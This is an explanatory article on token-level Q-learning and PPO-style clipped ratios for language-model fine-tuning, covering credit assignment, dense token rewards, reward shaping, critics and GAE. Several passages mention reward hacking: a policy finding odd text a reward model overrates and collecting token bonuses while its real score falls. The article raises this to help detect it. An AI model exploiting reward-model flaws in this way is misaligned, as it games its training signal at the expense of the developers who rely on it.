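# Token-level Q-learning and PPO-style clipped ratios for fine-tuning language models: how they work, what rewards and probabilities they need, and what that costs

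## Text generation as a series of token choices

Large language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and appends it to the text. In pre-training, the model learns these probabilities by predicting the next token of existing text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts them by having the model write a response, which a person or a program scores. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT brought this method to language models at scale in 2022, using the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Reinforcement learning is now central to how developers train models after pre-training.

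Training can change a language model only through the probabilities of single tokens, but the usual rewards score a whole response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists these rewards as a correctness score for a final answer, a human preference between complete responses, and a pass or fail from a suite of code tests. If a model writes a 2,000-token solution to a maths problem and gets the answer wrong, the algorithm receives one zero and must turn it into 2,000 adjustments, though perhaps only a dozen of those tokens contributed to the error. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a proof with a small calculation error near the end, where the common algorithms penalise all the sound reasoning before the error.

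### The token-level decision process

To reason precisely about single tokens, researchers describe text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. In this model, what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, which the model picks from a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 to 150,000. The transition appends that token to the state. An episode is one full response, which ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or hits a length limit.

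Appending a given token to a text always produces the same new text, whereas a robot's push can leave a cup in different places. All the randomness in text generation therefore comes from the model's choice of tokens. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that, as a result, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the environment contributes nothing to the gradient, and one forward pass through the model gives every number needed to compute the gradient. Anyone can also return to a half-finished response and have the model continue it again, as often as the budget allows.

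In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, so a language model is a policy over next tokens. Training involves up to three policies. The behaviour policy is whatever generated the training text. The current policy is the model being trained. The reference policy is a frozen starting model, usually a copy from just before reinforcement learning began, and training discourages the current policy from drifting too far from it. In the simplest training loop, the behaviour and current policies start each round with identical weights and differ after the first update. With logged data, the two may never have been similar, because the text can come from an older model, another company's model, or a group of human writers.

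### One score for the whole response

Where an answer is checkable, a program can supply the score. Where it isn't, developers train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a complete response and outputs one number. An early version appears in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where human labellers chose among four continuations of a text and the researchers fitted a reward model to their choices. The usual recipe now has people compare two responses. It assumes that the probability of preferring response y₁ to response y₂ is

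P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) ),

where x is the prompt, R is the reward model's score and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then raises the probability of the preferences that people actually expressed. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so the comparisons fix how much better one response is than another and leave the zero point of the scale free.

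Nobody judges individual tokens in this procedure. The whole-response reward model differs from the critic that PPO trains alongside the policy. According to Shen and colleagues, the critic estimates future value from partial text, while the reward model evaluates complete responses. The two are easy to confuse because both are often large language models that output a single number.

Training maximises the score minus a penalty for drift:

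J(π) = E[ R(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ],

where the average runs over prompts x and over responses y that the current policy π writes. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, between the current and the reference policy, and β sets how much it costs. The penalty keeps responses plausible by the standards of the reference policy. Without it, training can find strange text that the reward model happens to score highly, a failure that Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, give as a main reason for having the penalty at all. It has become less common, however. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that many developers who train reasoning models on checkable answers switch it off entirely.

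This objective carries over to the token-level process if every token gets a reward of zero except the last, which gets R(x, y). The rewards along a response then add up to its score, so the expected sum of token rewards equals the expected score. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) states this equality formally. The KL penalty on a response is also a sum of per-token penalties, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

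The equality depends on the discount factor γ. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay, so distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer at the end of a 200-token response would keep about 82% of its value at the first token, and the same answer after 2,000 tokens would keep about 14%. The model would learn to be brief even when brevity didn't help the user. Practitioners therefore nearly always set γ = 1, and everything below assumes this value. Yang and colleagues think a γ slightly below 1 might be a simple way to control length, but they found little work that had tried it. Lambert expects discounting may matter again for models that act over many steps with tools.

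### What a token is worth

Three quantities do most of the work in both families of methods. The state value V(s) is the expected final reward from the partial response s onward, with the policy writing the rest. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected final reward after the model appends token a to s, again with the policy writing everything that follows. The advantage is the difference:

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

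V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over all next tokens, weighted by the policy's probabilities. An advantage therefore measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at that point, and the advantages at any state average to zero under the same weighting.

For text with a terminal reward, two of the three collapse into one. Write s·a for the text s with token a appended. In general, Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for a plus the value of wherever a leads. The immediate reward is zero before the end, and a leads to s·a with certainty. If V of a finished response simply means its score, then

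Q(s, a) = V(s·a), and so Adv(s, a) = V(s·a) − V(s).

Wen and colleagues build their method on this identity, which treats a token's credit as the change in the expected final score from adding that token. Similarly, a goal in a football match can be valued by how much it changes a team's probability of winning. If training also applies a KL penalty to each token, the advantage becomes r + V(s·a) − V(s), where r is the token's penalty term.

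These values depend on the policy, so when training changes the policy, the value of every unfinished text can change too, even if the reward stays the same. The advantages along a response sum to R(x, y) − V(x), because the intermediate values cancel. This sum is the final score minus the policy's expected score given only the prompt.

A token's credit, as defined above, still has to be estimated. Estimating V(s) for a half-written proof requires completing the proof many times from that point or training a critic to predict the result, and Han and Hu note that the values of partial responses are often hard to learn.

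### One action or thousands

A simpler description of the same problem treats the prompt as the situation, the entire response as one action, and the score as the reward for that action. Reinforcement learning researchers call this single-action view a contextual bandit. *Leftover Lunch* (2023) adopts it because any existing classifier or hand-written scoring function can then serve as the reward.

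With γ = 1, the token-level and whole-response views have the same objective, as Brown and colleagues briefly argue. Both views use the same score, and the KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of the token-by-token divergences. Any policy therefore earns the same total under either view, so the best policy is also the same. With γ < 1 the equivalence fails, because discounting changes the token-level objective but not the whole-response objective, which involves only one action.

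The choice between the token view and the single-action view doesn't affect the objective, but it determines what an algorithm has to estimate. Standard PPO takes the token view and trains a critic to estimate the value of every prefix of every response. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the single-action view and trains a simpler value model, which predicts from the prompt alone the chance that the policy will solve it. The advantage is the score minus that prediction, and it is the same for every token in the response. On five sets of maths problems, SPPO averaged 48.1 with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, against 44.1 for standard PPO. At 7 billion parameters, the averages were 58.1 and 56.4.

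That is decent evidence that the single-action view can be the better engineering choice, but weaker evidence against token-level credit itself. At the smaller size, standard PPO finished slightly below the untrained model, which scored 45.0, so the comparison is with a critic that had failed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their plots show that the critic could tell good responses from bad only near the end of the text. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) makes a related point. If a critic's estimates are tiny compared with the final score, nearly every token in a response gets an advantage of the same sign. A token-level algorithm then behaves much like a single-action one, but still needs the extra computation for the critic.

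*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the token-level process is degenerate and amounts to a contextual bandit. It attributes this to the assumptions that a state is just the list of past tokens and that the algorithm spreads the final reward evenly over the response. Its main target is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular descendant of PPO that samples several responses to a prompt and credits each by how its score compares with the group's average. The criticism holds for GRPO, which does give every token in a response the same credit. But the argument depends on that even spread, because states made of past tokens can still differ in how much reward they are likely to lead to, and an algorithm that estimates their values could use those differences.

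### A two-token example

A two-token response illustrates all of this, and later sections reuse the example. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A, the policy generates C with probability 0.8, for a reward of 0, or D with probability 0.2, for a reward of 1. After B, there are two possible tokens, each with probability 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. There is no KL penalty.

The values follow from the end backwards:

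- V(A) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- V(B) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5
- V(start) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35

Writing A lowers the expected score from 0.35 to 0.2, so its advantage is −0.15. Writing B raises the expected score by 0.15. The table compares these token-level credits with the single-action credit, which is the score minus 0.35.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage of first token | Advantage of second token | Single-action credit, given to both |
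|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.4 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| A, D | 0.1 | 1 | −0.15 | +0.80 | +0.65 |
| B, either token | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |

In each row, the two token advantages add up to the single-action credit, as the telescoping sum requires. The single-action method assigns that whole amount to both tokens, so in the second row A gets +0.65 for a success that was due to D. But A also gets −0.35 in the first row, which occurs four times as often, so its average credit is 0.8 × (−0.35) + 0.2 × 0.65 = −0.15, which equals A's advantage. Han and Hu state more generally that the raw score of the response can replace the token's advantage in the unclipped update without changing the expected gradient. Token-level credit, if it is accurate, gives the same average with much less noise. The noise hardly matters with two tokens, but it matters a good deal with 2,000 tokens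 and a handful of samples.

In this example, B is the better first token if the current policy finishes the response, with a value of 0.5 against 0.2 for A. But A is better if the best available continuation follows, because A followed by D earns 1 and nothing after B earns more than 0.5.

An algorithm that uses the current policy's values will at first make A less likely, but it will also make D more likely after A. Since V(A) is the probability of D after A, A ranks above B once that probability passes 0.5, provided the policy still writes A often enough to get there. An algorithm that estimates the value of the best continuation ranks A higher from the start. Yang and colleagues describe a textbook example of this difference, a task called Cliff Walking, in which the shortest path runs along a cliff edge. Q-learning, which values the best continuation, learns that path, whereas SARSA,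 which accounts for its own occasional missteps, learns a longer and safer one. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) gives a precedent for language models, using a small decision problem where the best route passes through a state that poor examples also visit often. A method that learns only the average value of the recorded data, and then picks the highest-valued action, misses that route. In the two-token example, it would choose B, which is worth only 0.5.

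### Two families and a common claim

Methods that train a language model token by token fall into two families. One fits a Q-function, which predicts the final reward from choosing a given token, and then favours tokens with high predictions. The other, PPO and its descendants, scales each token's update by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to keep a single batch of data from changing the policy too much.

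People often claim that token-level Q-learning and PPO-style clipped ratios both require a per-token reward model and known data probabilities. A per-token reward model is a trained model that outputs a reward for every token. Known data probabilities are a record of how likely the behaviour policy was to write each token it wrote. The claim arises because Q-values and advantages are assigned to tokens, which suggests that rewards must be too, and because the ratio needs a denominator, which suggests that these probabilities must be known.

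PPO may not need a reward model that scores each token, and learning from another policy's text may not need an importance ratio. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024) trains a token-level reward model for PPO, but presents this as a departure from the traditional method, in which the score of the whole response arrives at the last token and earlier tokens carry only KL penalties. *ShiQ* (2025) cites methods that treat the whole response as a single action, including Direct Reward Optimization and Contrastive Policy Gradient, and learn from another policy's text without an importance ratio. The two requirements are separate, so a method can avoid one and still have the other.

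## Deciding what reward each token receives

Training requires a reward for every token, even if nearly all of those rewards are zero. Leaving the response's score at the final token takes the fewest resources. Developers can also spread that score over the tokens, train a separate model to score tokens, or take token rewards from a language model that has already learned from preferences. These options appear below roughly in order of the resources they require.

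### The terminal reward and the KL penalty

For a response of n tokens, *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* writes the rewards that standard PPO uses as

[ −KL₁, −KL₂, …, R − KLₙ ],

where R is the score for the whole response. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, spell out the penalty at token t:

KLₜ = β log( π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ).

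Suppose β is 0.1 and the current policy gives a token probability 0.6 where the reference policy gave it 0.3. The penalty is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. If the probabilities were swapped, the token would earn a bonus of the same size, so the KL term can raise the reward for individual tokens even though it lowers the reward on average. Without a KL penalty, the token rewards are [0, 0, …, R].

The first vector has a number in every position, but only R measures the quality of the response. The KL terms are dense, meaning that they give feedback at every token, but Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these terms contain no information about how to raise the score. Without R, training would only pull the policy back towards the reference.

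PPO updates a token according to its advantage, so a token with a reward of zero can still be updated. In the two-token example, A and B both receive a reward of zero, and nobody has to score either of them, but their advantages are −0.15 and +0.15.

### Neither family needs a per-token reward model

Neither PPO nor token-level Q-learning requires a per-token reward model. For each token, PPO needs an advantage and Q-learning needs a Q-value, and the expected final reward is enough to define both.

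Both families need a learning signal for each token, a number that determines whether the algorithm makes that token more or less likely. A developer can supply the signal with one of the methods below or estimate it from terminal rewards, for instance with a critic. The crudest estimate assigns every token the credit for the whole response.

Even that crude estimate can be hard to beat. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on competition maths with GRPO and compared several rules for dividing a response's credit among its tokens, none of which used a token-level reward model. With uniform credit, the trained model solved 62.0% of 200 held-out problems when it always chose its most probable token. It solved 60.0% with the best alternative and 52.0% with a rule that favoured surprising tokens. Each rule had one run of 100 steps, and the gap between the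 top two was only four problems, so this is weak evidence that uniform credit is better, but it also shows no clear benefit from the more elaborate rules.

The argument for denser rewards is thus about how quickly and how steadily a model learns.

### Spreading the score over the tokens

Attention Based Credit, the method of Chan and colleagues, gets its token rewards from the ordinary whole-response reward model. Such a model is usually a transformer, a network that combines information from different positions in a text using attention weights. These weights are never negative and add up to 1. The method works as follows:

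1. The policy writes a complete response, and the reward model computes the score R at the final position.
2. The software reads the attention weights that the model's last layer used at that position, and averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads.
3. It rescales the weights so that those on the response's own tokens add up to 1. Call the weight on token t αₜ.
4. Token t receives b × αₜ × R, and the last token also receives (1 − b) × R. The setting b, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the score moves away from the end.

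The rewards add up to R for any b. The reward model computes these weights anyway, so the method adds very little work.

Chan and colleagues compared attention weights with the terminal reward and with an even spread over all tokens, using PPO and a KL penalty in every case. When GPT-2 wrote film reviews, the average reward during training was 8.32 with attention weights, 7.21 with the terminal reward and 6.60 with the even spread. For summaries by a 6-billion-parameter model, the averages were almost level at 9.18, 9.03 and 9.03, in the same order. For dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model, they were 6.55, 5.78 and 6.44. An automated judge preferred the attention-trained model's dialogue answers to the terminal-reward model's 69% of the time.

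Response length affected stability most. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be 140–160 tokens long, training on the terminal reward often found a good policy and then lost it. Training stayed stable with all the spread-out rewards, including the even spread, which contains no information about which tokens mattered. So at least some of the benefit comes from spreading reward throughout the response, which makes the critic's prediction task easier. However, the researchers did little tuning and say other settings might have made training on the terminal reward stable too.

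Attention weights can't be negative, so using them to assign credit gives every token in a well-scored response a positive reward, including its mistakes. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a shared reward among contributors. Each piece of a response gets the average amount it adds to the score across every possible order of adding the pieces. Suppose one phrase scores 1 alone, another scores 2 alone, and together they score 5. The first phrase adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so it gets 2. The second gets 3, and the shares add up to the full score. In a generated film review, SCAR gave negative credit to "disturbing to sit through" and strong positive credit to "moving", while attention weights put most of the reward near the final full stop.

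Scoring the pieces is difficult. SCAR blanks out part of the response and runs the reward model on what remains, although that model was trained on complete responses. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't suit tasks where the reward comes from a program that only checks a final answer. The method is also slow, even with an approximation that avoids trying every combination of pieces. For longer responses, they therefore score phrases or sentences instead of single tokens. On a summarisation task, scoring these larger pieces took 7 GPU-hours per thousand steps, compared with 48 for single tokens.

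SCAR reached a higher test reward than the terminal reward on film reviews (9.27 against 6.86), summaries (4.35 against 1.60) and dialogue (7.31 against 6.93). Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' code for the reviews and the dialogue, yet the even spread scored higher than the terminal reward on reviews and lower on dialogue, the reverse of the earlier result on both tasks. This may be partly because one study measured reward during training and the other afterwards. Even so, a modest gap between two ways of spreading a reward is weak evidence that one is better.

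*S2T-RLHF* first divides the reward model's score for a response among its sentences, on the reasoning that people judge claims and sentences, so a preference between two responses gives little information about any single word. It replaces each sentence with several alternatives and measures how the score changes. A bargaining formula turns these effects into shares that add up to the score, and a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In practice, the algorithm multiplies the response's overall advantage by a bounded factor for each token, which limits the harm from a bad allocation.

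With a 9-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o-mini as judge, S2T-RLHF won 51.5% of comparisons against Attention Based Credit and lost 38.0%. With a separate reward model as judge, it won 45.8% against SCAR and lost 44.1%, and it lost to one of these methods on several safety datasets.

### When added rewards change the best policy

Changing the rewards could change what the policy learns to write. The standard protection is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. It starts by assigning a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every partial text s. With γ = 1, the extra reward for adding token a is

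F(s, a) = Φ(s·a) − Φ(s).

Over a whole response, these extra rewards telescope:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(x)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(x).

Here x is the prompt and sₙ is the finished response. If every finished response has potential 0, the total added is −Φ(x), which is the same for every response to that prompt, so neither the ranking of responses nor the best policy can change. Any bonus for reaching a promising partial text is subtracted by the end of the response.

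In the two-token example, the best response is A followed by D, which scores 1. The table shows each token's reward under three schemes.

| Response | Original score | Potential of 0.3 on A | Score split evenly | Permanent bonus of 0.6 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0 | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| A, D | 1 | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, either token | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |

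The potential and the even split do not change any total reward. The permanent bonus makes B the best first token, and any bonus above 0.5 would do the same. A token-level reward model could easily make the mistake of giving B such a bonus, because B leads to higher scores than A under the starting policy.

Shaping with a true potential doesn't alter the advantages either, because it lowers V(s) and every Q-value at a partial text s by the same amount, Φ(s). It can change how easily an algorithm estimates the advantages, though. If Φ equals V for unfinished text, A immediately receives 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15, which is its advantage, so the algorithm doesn't need to look ahead. The ideal potential is therefore the state value, which is what a critic is trained to estimate.

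Cao and colleagues give a simpler proof that SCAR is safe. Its rewards add up to the original total for every response, so every policy has the same expected return. The same argument covers the version of Attention Based Credit described above. In another version, Chan and colleagues add the attention rewards on top of the terminal reward. The potential then ends at R instead of 0, so every score doubles. This preserves the ranking of scores but halves the relative weight of a KL penalty.

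Keeping the total reward the same preserves the objective, but the way it is divided among tokens can still mislead the algorithm. PPO credits a token with the rewards from that token onwards, which assumes that later choices can't affect earlier rewards. Spreading a score after the response is complete breaks this assumption. Suppose "A, D" scores 1, and a third token, E, could also follow A, for a score of 0.6. If the attention weights put 80% of the score for "A, D" on A, then D receives only 0.2. If they split the score for "A, E" equally, E receives 0.3. PPO would then favour E over D, although D leads to the better response. Leaving half the score at the last token restores the right order here, with 0.6 for D and 0.45 for E. This is a good reason to keep some of the score at the end.

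### Training a model to score tokens

A per-token reward model needs training data with information about individual tokens, and edited responses are one source. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* takes the less preferred response from each pair in an existing dataset and has Claude 2 improve it with as few changes as possible. For example, one response listed the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust as oxygen, silicon and iron, and the edit replaced iron with aluminium. The reward model assigns a reward to every token, and training pushes the average for the edited response above the average for the original. Since most of the text is identical, training mainly affects the rewards for the changed words. PPO then uses the per-token rewards [R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ] instead of a single reward at the end of the response.

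The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with Claude judging its answers against those of an older OpenAI model. Standard PPO won 46.5% of comparisons and the token-level method won 51.6%. But a third model, trained on the same edited data with an ordinary whole-response reward, won 51.2%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the edits, and the remaining 0.4 points are well within the reported error of 1.8. Claude models both made the edits and judged the results, so the gain may partly reflect similarities between the editor and the judge. The token-level method reached its best performance in half the PPO training time, two hours instead of four.

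The reward vector also makes the total reward depend on response length. The reward model learns to rank responses by their average token reward, but PPO with γ = 1 maximises the sum. If every token has a reward of 0.1, a 200-token response gets twice the total reward of a 100-token response with the same average. No potential term cancels this difference, so the best policy can change.

Edits can also supervise reasoning. In *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to rewrite wrong solutions with minimal changes. The model gives a low probability to tokens it would probably replace, so they set each token's reward to its probability minus 0.5. They clipped rewards to between −0.1 and 0 in wrong solutions, to avoid penalizing sound steps, and to between 0 and 0.5 in correct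 ones.

Preferences between whole responses can be enough on their own. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, call their method Q-RM. Its network reads a partial response and a candidate next token and outputs a number Z. For each preference pair, training averages Z over the two responses and fits

P(preferred response wins) = σ( β × (average Z, preferred − average Z, rejected) − m ),

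where m is a fixed margin. The data contain no judgments of single tokens. The derivation then shows that differences in Z between possible next tokens can stand in for differences in the best achievable Q. It assumes that the ideal policy has one clear choice at nearly every point, and it treats as constant a term that really varies from pair to pair.

Although Q-RM is called a reward model, it estimates action values, so adding up its outputs would count the same final reward again at every token. PPO instead rescales Z, subtracts the KL penalty and a learned state value, and uses the result directly as the token's advantage.

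To test it, Chen and colleagues sampled 108 answers per maths question from nine models, and paired correct with incorrect answers to make about 140,000 preference pairs. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Q-RM on these pairs and used it to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. The policy's average accuracy on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, rose from 45.33% before reinforcement learning to 52.59% with PPO and Q-RM, compared with 46.74% with PPO and a whole-response reward model of the same size. PPO with Q-RM also matched the GSM8K accuracy of PPO with the whole-response model using about a twelfth of the training samples.

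The PPO comparison favors Q-RM because the PPO runs used a discount factor of 0.9. At that setting, a terminal reward loses more than 99% of its value within 50 tokens, while Q-RM's estimates reach every token at full strength. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that needs no critic, gives a better comparison, and there Q-RM led by 53.28% to 48.58%. RLOO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, reached 50.25% with the whole-response reward model, so Q-RM's advantage over it is smaller, at about three points, but still worthwhile. However, all these baselines used a learned reward model, even though a program could have checked the answers to these problems directly.

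A developer who chooses a reward model by held-out accuracy alone can choose the wrong one. In the study, the whole-response model picked the correct answer in held-out GSM8K pairs more often than Q-RM did, but training with it produced a worse policy. With REINFORCE, the policy trained with the whole-response model solved 67.55% of the problems, compared with 72.10% for the policy trained with Q-RM. The usual accuracy test measures whether a reward model ranks finished responses correctly, but reinforcement learning also depends on which tokens get the credit.

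### Using log-probability ratios as rewards

A language model trained on preferences can also supply token rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model or any sampling. The result is a policy π_dpo whose probabilities, compared with the reference policy's, reflect what people preferred, for reasons that a later section derives. Zhong and colleagues use this comparison in a method called Reinforced Token Optimization:

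1. Train π_dpo on the preference data and freeze it.
2. Have the current policy write a response to each prompt.
3. Give each token the reward β₁ log(π_dpo / π_ref) − β₂ log(π / π_ref), with all probabilities taken at that token. The second term is the usual KL penalty.
4. Add the score from a small whole-response reward model at the last token, which discourages extremely short or long responses.
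5. Update the policy with PPO, and repeat from step 2.

A token therefore receives a positive preference reward when the DPO model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. Zhong and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers to user requests. The scores below include the benchmarks' corrections for length or style.

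| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.22 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| PPO with terminal reward | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 14.5 |
| Reinforced Token Optimization | 27.00 | 20.3 |

The method matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data and kept improving after PPO levelled off. SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use reinforcement learning, came within two points of the method on AlpacaEval 2, achieving much of the same gain with less compute. The method's lead on Arena-Hard is more convincing.

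Chen and colleagues object that probability is a poor measure of quality, since a model can be confident and wrong. In a worked maths problem, they found that log-ratio rewards were large on line breaks and small on the numbers that determined the answer. That is only one example, but log-ratio rewards also did slightly worse in their experiments, where REINFORCE averaged 47.55% on the maths problems with them and 48.58% with the whole-response reward model. Log ratios may work better for conversation, where style matters a lot, than for arithmetic.

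### The case for and against dense rewards

The best-supported advantage of dense rewards is faster learning. With Attention Based Credit, the film-review policy reached the terminal-reward run's best reward in fewer than half as many steps, and the edit-based and log-ratio methods also learned faster than standard PPO. Dense rewards also made training steadier on long responses, but the runs that showed this only went up to 160 tokens, far fewer than the thousands in a modern reasoning trace.

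Zhong and colleagues also argue theoretically that token rewards can reduce the number of responses a learner must try. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of H tokens, a learner given only whole-response scores may have to try all Aᴴ responses to find the best one. With accurate token rewards, it needs at most about A^(ξ+1) tries, where ξ is small when a strong language model already gives the best response a high probability. For two tokens, three steps and ξ = 1, that is 4 tries instead of 8. Because the proof assumes correct token rewards, it shows the value of knowing which tokens are good, but it doesn't support merely spreading a response's score across its tokens, which adds no such knowledge.

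That knowledge is expensive if people label tokens or steps, and error-prone if a model infers the labels. *S2T-RLHF* argues that preferences are noisy and apply to whole responses, so dividing them too finely turns one uncertain judgment into hundreds of unreliable ones. Its results only partly support this. At ordinary settings, a version with token-level weights but no sentence-level allocation drifted further from the reference policy than terminal-reward training did, with an average KL of 0.0090 against 0.0052 late in the run. But its training objective fluctuated slightly less, and the full sentence-and-token method drifted almost as far, at 0.0084.

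Dense rewards speed up optimisation, so the policy can also exploit flaws in the reward model sooner. Chan and colleagues raise this risk about their own method, and Cao and colleagues' summarisation results may be an example. SCAR raised the reward by 2.75 over the terminal-reward baseline. Under the preference formula, people would prefer SCAR's summaries about 94% of the time with a gap of that size, but an independent language model chose them 61.2% of the time. SCAR's summaries were probably better, but by much less than the reward model's scores implied.

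### How bad token rewards show up in a run

The clearest warning sign is a policy that keeps moving away from the reference while its score gets worse. *S2T-RLHF* shows this in an illustrative run at a high learning rate. Under both Attention Based Credit and SCAR, the KL divergence rose while the reward swung up and down. The reward then fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. At around step 450, the KL under Attention Based Credit also began to spike. The drop in reward matters more than its sign, because a preference-trained score has no natural zero point. Rising KL alone is not a problem, because a policy has to move away from the reference to improve.

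This check works only if the developer logs the whole-response score separately from the token rewards. If the policy has learned to collect token bonuses, its total reward will rise while the score for its finished responses stays flat or falls. Response length is worth plotting on the same chart, particularly when PPO sums rewards that a model learned as averages.

It also helps to measure how concentrated the credit is. Lafuente-Mercado uses the effective-token ratio, 1 / (T × Σ wₜ²), where T is the number of tokens and the weights wₜ add up to 1. Even credit gives a ratio of 1. Three rules based on the model's output probabilities gave ratios between 0.05 and 0.07, equivalent to about 30 tokens in a 500-token response sharing all the credit equally. When the ratio is this low, it's worth checking which tokens get the credit, and line breaks or final full stops would be a bad sign. A low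 ratio doesn't prove that the rewards are bad, though. One of the three rules, which favours tokens that make the next choice more certain, also had the highest share of problems solved within four attempts.

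## Estimating how much each token helped

With a terminal reward, PPO gets one score per response but needs an advantage for every token. Dense rewards can supply some of this per-token credit. Standard PPO instead uses a critic, a second network that predicts the final score from partial text. It computes each token's advantage from those predictions and the actual score, then uses the advantage in its clipped loss (see the next section).

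### Training the critic

Developers usually build the critic from a copy of the starting language model or the reward model, and replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. This second large model greatly increases the memory needed for training.

The critic learns from responses that the policy has just written. For the partial text sₜ, the return Gₜ is the sum of the rewards from that point to the end, and training minimises the average over all tokens of

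( V(sₜ) − Gₜ )².

Without a KL penalty, Gₜ equals the final score at every position. All 2,000 partial texts in a failed solution therefore get a target of 0, including those from before the mistake. The critic can still learn the right values, because the prediction that minimises squared error is the average target. In the two-token example, the text A has a target of 0 in 80% of cases and 1 in the other 20%, so the best prediction is 0.2, which is V(A). Lambert explains that if the token rewards include a KL penalty, the critic predicts the return after the penalties.

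Averaging is easy in the example because the policy writes A half the time. But two real solutions almost never share the same first 1,000 tokens, so the critic is trained on only one outcome for that opening and has to estimate the average from similar texts. The correct predictions also change whenever the policy does.

### From predictions to advantages

PPO usually turns these predictions into advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and tested on simulated robots learning to walk. It starts from the one-step residual, which compares the critic's predictions before and after a token:

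δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Here rₜ is the token's own reward, and V counts as zero once the response has ended. GAE adds up the residuals from the current token to the end, and multiplies each by λ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every token of distance:

Advₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the policy writes A and then D in the two-token example, and the critic is exact. Writing A moves the prediction from 0.35 to 0.2, so δ₁ = 0 + 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15. Writing D ends the response with a reward of 1, so δ₂ = 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.80.

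| λ | Advantage of A | Advantage of D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 + 0.80 = 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | −0.15 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 0 | −0.15 | 0.80 |

D's advantage is the same in every row because no token follows it, but A's changes sign. With λ = 0, A's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction. With λ = 1, the predictions in between cancel and the advantage becomes R − V(sₜ).

Both settings are right on average. With λ = 0, an exact critic gives A a credit of −0.15 every time. With λ = 1, A gets the single-action credit from the earlier table, which varies between responses, so the algorithm needs many samples for the average to approach −0.15.

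The comparison reverses if the critic is wrong, for example if it predicts 0.6 after A instead of 0.2. With λ = 0, A's advantage is +0.25 in every response, and more data won't correct the error. With λ = 1, A's advantage doesn't depend on that prediction and still averages −0.15. The advantages of C and D change from −0.2 and 0.8 to −0.6 and 0.4, but the expected update stays the same because both shift by the same amount.

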